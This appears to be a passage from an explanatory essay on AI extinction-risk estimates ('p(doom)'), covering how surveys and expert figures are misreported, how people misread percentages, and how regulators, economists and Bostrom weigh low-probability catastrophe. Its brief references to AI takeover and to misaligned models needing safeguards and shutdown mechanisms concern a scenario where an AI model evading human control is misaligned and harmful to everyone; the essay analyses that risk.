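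Critics of the claim have sometimes exaggerated too, by suggesting that hardly anyone was willing to answer the question. AI Impacts explains in its FAQ that it shows most questions to a random fraction of participants so that it can ask more questions. This makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them. In the 2023 survey, which used the same method, at least 95% of participants answered some version of each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction.

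AI Impacts asked about five long-run outcomes of AI in both 2022 and 2023, and the answers support something close to the original claim. In 2022, 48% of participants gave a probability of at least 10% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and a quarter gave it 0%. These probabilities are conditional, however, because AI Impacts told participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

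An accurate sentence about the 2022 survey might read: "Of the AI researchers who answered, 48% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if machines come to surpass people at every task." A reporter should add that 17% of those invited replied. Using a more recent survey would be better still.

Medians are easy to misreport. As AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains, a median of 5% means that the researcher in the middle gave a 5% chance. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster. Gizmodo covered the 2023 survey under the headline *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, but the researchers' answers ran from 0% to well over half. The headline also leaves out disempowerment, which the question included. The article opens with AI becoming "uncontrollable", but the median for the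 question about losing control was 10%.

IFLScience called the 5% a mean, but the mean was about 16%, so readers would have thought the average answer was about a third of its real size. TIME avoided all these mistakes by writing that a majority of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes".

### What lists leave out

The most widely copied list of p(doom) figures puts everyone's number in a single column and explains some of them in footnotes. According to those notes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's figure of at least 99.9% covers the next hundred years, Hubinger's covers the next ten, and Geoffrey Irving's applies only if someone creates superintelligence. The 5–50% from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, includes every way humans might doom themselves with AI playing some causal role. Because the figures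 cover different periods, conditions and outcomes, sorting the column doesn't rank these people by how worried they are.

The list also turns words into numbers. It puts Sam Altman at ">0%", but the note gives his view as "big enough to take seriously", which is more informative. LeCun's "<0.01%" comes with the comment that the risk is "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Turning that comparison into a percentage requires an estimate of the asteroid risk.

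The entry for Holden Karnofsky is the most misleading. He used "10–90%" to criticise people who were too sure whether an AI takeover would happen, but the list presents it as his own estimate, which could have been 20% or 70%. He was also writing only about a "nearcast", which he explains on his blog, Cold Takes, as a scenario where transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. The entry omits that assumption, so the range reads as a forecast for the whole future.

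The list leaves out people who think nobody can give a sensible number, so it makes giving one look more common than it is. It still helps readers find the original interviews. A new list should add columns for the event, the deadline, any condition and the speaker's exact words.

### What people hear in a percentage

An accurate sentence can still mislead if readers understand the percentage differently from the person who gave it. Weather forecasts are the best-studied case. Vankita Brown, a social scientist who works for the US National Weather Service on how the public interprets forecasts, told Connecticut Public (2014) that even she wasn't sure how to interpret a 20% chance of rain.

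In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what the forecast in the title means. Participants chose the best and worst of three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last of these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it as the best, but only between a fifth and a third of people in each European city did. The Europeans most often chose 30% of the time as the best interpretation and the correct one as the worst.

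Some participants gave their own interpretations of the forecast. Several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain. A woman in Berlin said it meant that 30 out of 100 clouds in the sky are black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues found that most participants understood what 30% is but were unsure what it was 30% *of*, which the researchers call the reference class. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

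The misunderstanding did little harm with rain forecasts. On average, people who interpreted the percentage correctly would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, while those who thought it referred to the share of the region or of the day would take one at 51% and 54%, respectively. But someone who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the day believes it will definitely rain, when the day could stay dry.

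Readers could misread estimates of extinction risk in similar ways. They could take "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone" to mean that AI will kill 10% of people, or that one in ten experts expects extinction. The death of 10% of people would be a different event, with more than 800 million deaths. There seems to be no comparable study of how people understand extinction estimates, so we don't know how common these mistakes are.

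Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class. For example, a forecaster would say that in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction, there is at least a trace of rain the next day. This only partly works for extinction, because there are no similar decades to count. A reporter can still describe the event fully, as the death of every human because of AI, and say that the percentage is how strongly one person believes it will happen. A young woman in Athens came close to the right idea when she explained a 30% chance of rain: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." That is a good way to picture a credence, as long as readers understand that the number doesn't come from counting cases.

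### Reporting a low risk as no risk

An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer et al. that when he and his colleagues gave percentages, journalists turned them into "it will rain or it will not rain". Reporting a 10% estimate as a prediction that the event will happen is a mistake of this kind, but reporting it as a prediction that the event won't happen can do more harm.

By late March 2009, small tremors had been shaking the Italian city of L'Aquila for months. On 31 March, members of a government commission on major risks met there, and one of the seismologists said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that he couldn't rule it out. Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that residents should relax with a glass of wine. Six days after the meeting,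 an earthquake killed more than 300 people. Some survivors said that their relatives had stayed indoors that night, despite smaller shocks in the evening, because the experts had reassured them.

An Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter in 2012. An appeal court cleared the scientists two years later and gave De Bernardinis a shorter sentence.

Most swarms of small tremors end without a large earthquake, so it was reasonable to call one "unlikely" whatever happened next, but saying there was "no danger" would have been wrong even if the city had never had another earthquake.

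The same thing can easily happen with AI. Hubinger wrote that he thinks "the risk from present models is low", and a headline saying he considers today's AI safe would overstate his view. A survey with a median of 5% justifies neither "Experts say AI will wipe us out" nor "Experts say AI won't". Reporters who want to reassure their readers should still include the number, and "Probably not, but he puts the chance above 10%" is short enough for a news bulletin.

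### A checklist and two headlines

Before publishing or repeating an estimate:

- Find the original statement, and copy its exact words and date.
- Name the person who gave the number, and say whether they were speaking for their employer.
- Keep the event as the speaker described it. If the description is vague, quote it.
- Give the deadline as a year or a number of years. If the speaker gave none, say so.
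- Put any condition, such as "if superintelligence is built", in the same sentence as the number.
- Keep "more than", "at least" and both ends of a range.
- Write "estimates" or "puts the chance at", and write that AI "will" do something, not that it "could".
- Say that the figure is a personal judgement, unless the speaker has published a calculation.
- For a survey, say who replied, what share of those invited they were, and whether the figure is a mean, a median or a share of respondents.
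- Read the headline and summary without the article, and check that the speaker would agree with them.

The Auton AI News headline, "10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon", could have been "Anthropic Researcher Puts Chance of AI Killing Everyone by 2036 Above 10%". Coxon's resignation was newsworthy even without a number.

Gizmodo's headline "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction" could have been "Most AI Researchers in Survey See at Least a 5% Risk of Human Extinction or Disempowerment", which is four words longer.

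## How to decide what a low probability calls for

A loss can be worth preventing even if it probably won't happen. One way to compare such losses is to calculate the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If all 8.3 billion people alive face a 0.1% chance of dying together, the expected loss is 8.3 million lives. Gowers uses this calculation to support Jacob Tsimerman's safety institute. If mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, they save more than eight million expected lives.

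His 0.1% is how much the work lowers the risk, not the risk itself. It has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Lowering a 10% risk by a thousandth of its value would save only a tenth as many expected lives, about 830,000.

The calculation treats a 0.1% chance of everyone dying as equal to the certain death of 8.3 million people. Many would think the gamble worse, because extinction also prevents all later generations. On the other hand, everyone alive today will die eventually, so preventing extinction only lengthens their lives.

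The calculation also assumes that the work helps. If the work had only a one in ten chance of achieving the 0.1-point cut and otherwise did nothing, the expected saving would again be 830,000 lives. The work could even backfire. The forum post *a simple model of agi deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish developers might take bigger risks than would be good for humanity. Expected loss also leaves out what prevention costs.

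### How 10% compares with the limits regulators set

People call Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" a low probability because it is well below 50%. Safety regulators would consider it enormous.

Aircraft designers aim for less than one accident from system failures per ten million flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. They assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each one may happen at most once in a billion hours. European rules call a failure that rare "extremely improbable", according to the training firm Sassofia (2024).

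Nuclear regulators also demand that worse accidents be rarer. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets dose targets for people living near a site. For faults that could occur more than once in 1,000 years, the target is at most 1 millisievert, which is less than most people receive from natural sources each year. For faults rarer than once in 10,000 years, the target is 100 millisieverts. ONR also has a target for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees most other British workplaces, publishes limits for the risk to one person.

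The table converts these figures to a period of ten years, to match Hubinger's.

| Risk | Limit or target as stated | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Death from an aircraft system failure, for someone who flies 50 hours a year | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 1 in 20,000 |
| Death of a worker in a dangerous job (British limit) | 1 in 1,000 a year | About 1 in 100 |
| Death of a member of the public because of an industrial site (British limit) | 1 in 10,000 a year | About 1 in 1,000 |
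| Accident at a nuclear site that kills 100 or more people (British target) | 1 in 100,000 a year | About 1 in 10,000 |
| AI kills everyone (Hubinger's estimate) | More than 10% in ten years | More than 1 in 10 |

Hubinger's minimum is therefore about ten times the British limit for the most dangerous jobs and 100 times the limit for the public. No regulator has set a limit for the risk of killing everyone. If the nuclear target became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the allowed chance of extinction would be about one in eight trillion per year. No company could ever show that it had met that target.

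Hubinger's figure isn't based on tests, as an engineer's would be. But even when nobody can calculate the risk, regulators expect the operator of a plant or aircraft to show that it is safe enough.

Regulators also tolerate some risk because people want electricity and flights. AI could bring much larger benefits, so the limits set for those industries don't determine how much AI risk to accept, but they do show that a 10% chance of catastrophe isn't small.

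### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

In December 2024, astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. They calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January 2025 that chance passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies governments and the United Nations. It peaked at about 3% on 18 February, and within a week further observations had reduced it to a few thousandths of one percent.

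The rise came from better measurements, not from anyone's mistake. Early observations gave only a wide band of places where the asteroid might be in 2032, and Earth took up a small part of it. As the band narrowed, Earth took up a larger share of it, so the probability rose until new measurements put Earth outside the band.

Astronomers responded to the 3% chance of impact by pointing more telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope, at the asteroid. Space agencies began to discuss what they could do if the risk remained, but nobody evacuated a city or launched a spacecraft. This was sensible because the observations required few resources, could settle whether the asteroid would hit, and left nearly eight years to act.

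AI lacks a measurement this decisive. The best one the Forecasting Research Institute found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters. Waiting for the probability to settle is therefore a poor plan, though better observations are still worth funding.

### Arthur Compton's three in a million

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could get hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project.

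The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if calculations showed more than about three chances in a million that the explosion would destroy the earth. The figure came out slightly lower, she wrote, and the work continued.

Three in a million was thus the highest risk Compton would accept, though people often quote it as the physicists' estimate. Even in Buck's version, the estimate was a separate, slightly lower number, and it isn't clear that anyone ever calculated one. Hans Bethe, who checked the physics in 1942, insisted that the bomb could not ignite the air. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues argued that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. They gave no probability but recommended more work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

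About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so Compton's limit amounted to an expected loss of roughly 7,000 lives. He would have accepted that risk because he feared that Nazi Germany might build the bomb first. Jacob Coxon says that people at Anthropic reason similarly about less responsible rivals, but Hubinger's minimum is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

### When the argument for a tiny risk may be wrong

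The 1946 report illustrates a general problem with very small probabilities. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has really given the risk on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't:

overall risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

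Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error, and a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does. The first part of the sum is still about one in a billion. The second is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is nearly the whole total. The total therefore depends far more on how likely the experts are to have made a mistake than on their estimate of one in a billion.

A 1% chance of error is a fair assumption, even for experts. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts that found the wrong dose in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on it, and a check of two leading journals that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. In a famous case from 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because physicists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

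*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. A physicist there had put the probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of being right, so the figure means only that disaster is practically impossible if the physicist's argument is correct. It doesn't measure how likely the argument is to be correct.

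A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk when both fail is still 5%, the overall risk falls to about 1 in 200,000.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong matters most for people who are nearly certain. Yann LeCun's figure was under 0.01%. Someone who finds his reasons persuasive, but thinks there is a 10% chance they are wrong and would put the risk at 5% if they were, should estimate an overall risk of about 0.5%, some fifty times higher. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe, but thinks there is a 10% chance their argument is flawed and would put the risk at 10% if it were, should estimate about 91%.

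Hubinger's 10% estimate would change much less. Correcting it for small errors might add a thousandth of a percentage point. His argument could still be badly wrong, but an estimate of 10% already makes a large allowance for that.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked in a 2024 paper what one-off risk of AI killing everyone would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops making people better off. He was surprised to find that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

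*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2026, shows the dependence on income clearly. It compares a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with a gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes consumption grow much faster. It finds the extinction risk at which the two are equally good.

Suppose that AI would bring 20% growth and that people discount the future by 1% a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, developing AI is worthwhile at any extinction risk below 59%. If well-being instead levels off towards a maximum as people get richer, the highest acceptable risk is about 7 in a million. Changing only the assumption about well-being therefore changes the acceptable risk by a factor of almost 90,000.

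The second answer is so low because the model assumes that people today already have practically all the well-being that money can bring. Well-being in the model equals 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, so it can never exceed 1. If people now lived at only ten times subsistence, their well-being would be 0.9 and unlimited wealth would add another 0.1, so they might accept a risk of several percent. The answer therefore depends heavily on what counts as subsistence, which nobody can measure well.

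Growiec and Prettner consider the levelling-off version more realistic and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That may be right, but a government should not adopt either 59% or 7 in a million as its limit. The model also leaves out longer lives, which greatly affected Jones's result.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. He starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death when they decide on safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. GDP per person is about $85,000 a year, so Americans should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the risk. The calculation counts only people alive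 today.

But money may not remove all of the risk. In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1%, and half of that is unavoidable. Spending a year's GDP would halve the avoidable part, and spending another would halve what was left. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year for the ten years, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. That would cut the avoidable risk from 0.5% to about 0.17%, and the total risk from 1% to about 0.67%.

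This recommendation looks far too high by Jones's own valuation. The programme would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefit with one year of spending instead of ten. If the risk started at 10% and the programme again removed a third of it, the benefit would be about $333,000, well above the cost.

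In the published chapter, Jones keeps his broader conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. We can check when this is true without using his model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk and less than a hundredth of a 10% risk. Nobody knows how much risk the money would remove, but it is easier to debate whether it would remove this minimum than to debate exactly how much spending is optimal.

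Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up almost 4% of GDP because of a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. This shows that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk well below 1%, though Jones doesn't claim that the amount was right.

### Pascal's mugging

In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the stranger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's doubts. If Pascal decides purely by expected value, he has to hand over his wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. The worry is that tiny chances of vast gains or losses will dominate every choice, and that anyone can exploit this by making up a big enough number.

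*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking warnings more seriously when the possible disaster is bigger, argues that this objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That is true of figures like 10%, or even 0.1%. There is no agreed threshold below which the objection applies, but it must be lower than one in a million, since governments and aircraft makers routinely spend money to prevent disasters less likely than that.

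A better test is whether the case for acting depends on an astronomical stake. A 0.1% chance of extinction means 8.3 million expected deaths, even if we ignore everyone not yet born. A 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of a black hole means practically none, and could justify action only if we assumed an astronomical number of future lives. The objection applies to arguments that need such an assumption.

Some arguments about AI are of that kind, because they rest on the trillions of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that governments that followed such reasoning would have to reduce the risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which no democracy could accept. They show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

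A small contribution differs from the mugging if thousands of researchers together could lower the risk noticeably. The objection can still seem to apply because one researcher might lower the risk by only one in a billion, which is worth about eight expected lives. The decision should depend on whether the researchers' joint effort has a real chance of helping.

### Acting on numbers nobody trusts

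Critics of p(doom) point out that an expected-loss calculation is no more reliable than the probabilities in it. If the probability of extinction is a guess, multiplying it by the world's population of 8.3 billion gives an expected number of deaths that is also a guess.

People who refuse to use a number still have to make a decision, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned that its seals might fail in cold weather. Like AI researchers, the engineers had no large statistical trials to point to, so NASA had to rely on imprecise and disputed judgements when it decided to launch.

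Aviation regulators sometimes face risks that they can't calculate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that so many things can lead to an emergency evacuation that nobody can work out the probabilities. The US agency therefore exempts evacuation equipment from its probability rules and requires particular design features or proof of reliability instead.

According to Sassofia, European aircraft designers also have to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, however unlikely the failure. The same rule would make sense for AI companies. A lab that relied on one safeguard to stop a misaligned model would break the rule, and we could see that without knowing anybody's p(doom).

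We also rarely need an exact probability. If a measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%, people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 30% can both support the measure.

### The cost of waiting

If slowing AI down had no downsides, almost any risk would justify it. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the downsides could be very large. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

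His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it goes well, their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%. Bostrom says he is considering only the interests of people alive today, not those who might be born later, and notes that from a less restricted point of view even very long delays could in theory be best. In an online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

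The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a few companies would be deciding for everyone. Bostrom does recognise that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch, while the young and healthy can wait longer.

"Now or never" is also an unrealistic choice, so Bostrom asks how long it would be worth waiting while safety improves. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. It is longer when the initial risk is high, and shorter when safety research is very fast or very slow, since a long wait is then unnecessary or achieves little. He suspects researchers will learn most once they have the finished system to study, so he often favours moving quickly until it exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. That plan only works if the system is safe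 to study and its developers actually pause.

His basic model probably exaggerates the cost of short delays. It gets a life expectancy of 40 years by assuming that 2.5% of people die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population.

This changes how much a year's delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the risk from launching now is 10%, and superintelligence would end nearly all other deaths if it went well. At a death rate of 2.5%, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 7.7%. At the actual death rate, bringing it below 9.3% is enough.

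A pause could also go wrong, and Bostrom lists many ways it might. For example, work could move to less scrupulous developers or secret military projects, or a pause that came too early could discredit later ones. Computer chips could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some are also reasons not to try one. The mathematician Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

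Other dangers continue during a pause. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, with roughly ten percentage points of that from AI. That leaves nearly seven points for everything else, or about 0.07 points a year. If aligned AI would remove those other dangers, each year of delay adds about 0.07 points of risk from nuclear war, engineered viruses and the like. The delay still lowers total risk if a year's safety research takes a whole point off the risk from AI, but raises it if the research takes off only a hundredth of a point.

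### What to do at 1% and at 50%

People who disagree about the probability can still work out which measures they disagree about. The table shows what share of the extinction risk each measure would have to remove to be worth doing. The figures for the spending programmes assume a value of $10 million per American life, and those for the delay use the actual death rate.

| Measure | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
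|---|---|---|---|
| The US spends $10 billion a year for ten years | 0.3% of the risk | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| The US spends 1% of GDP a year for ten years | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| The US spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years | More than all of it | 13% | 3% |
| Everyone delays superintelligence by a year | 75% | 7% | 0.8% |

At a 1% probability of catastrophe, spending $10 billion a year on safety research and testing pays for itself if it removes one three-hundredth of the risk. People who estimate 1% and people who estimate 50% should both support that spending, unless they think the research is nearly useless. They should also agree on letting outsiders test models, making companies report incidents promptly, having a rehearsed way to shut systems down, and checking who orders dangerous DNA. These measures cost little compared with the possible loss, and most would also help against ordinary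 hacking, terrorism or the next pandemic.

People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% should disagree about a long halt. For a year's delay to be worthwhile, it has to remove three-quarters of the risk at 1%, which is a lot to expect from one year's research, but less than a hundredth at 50%. The case for delay is stronger for anyone who doubts that superintelligence would soon end most deaths, or who cares about future generations, and weaker for anyone who expects other countries to cheat. According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more for safety, at least in the short term, than the mathematics his institute plans to work on. But a treaty is much harder to get, and the case for it depends much more on the probability of catastrophe.

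A conditional pause is easier to agree on. Governments or companies would decide in advance which test results would stop a release and what would have to change before it could go ahead. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects the tests to go well and the rule to cause little disruption, while someone who puts it at 50% expects the rule to stop a dangerous system. Bostrom also finds that making the launch depend on test results is better than fixing a date, but that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

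Higher estimates don't always lead to more action. Growiec and Prettner's *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the greater the threat of extinction, the less incentive people have to invest in avoiding it. If you think most of a 50% risk is unavoidable, you expect less of a future to protect, so anything whose benefits come later seems less worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to personal plans. Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement, but a reader whose estimate is closer to 10% than to his should keep saving, because they will most likely live to need the money.
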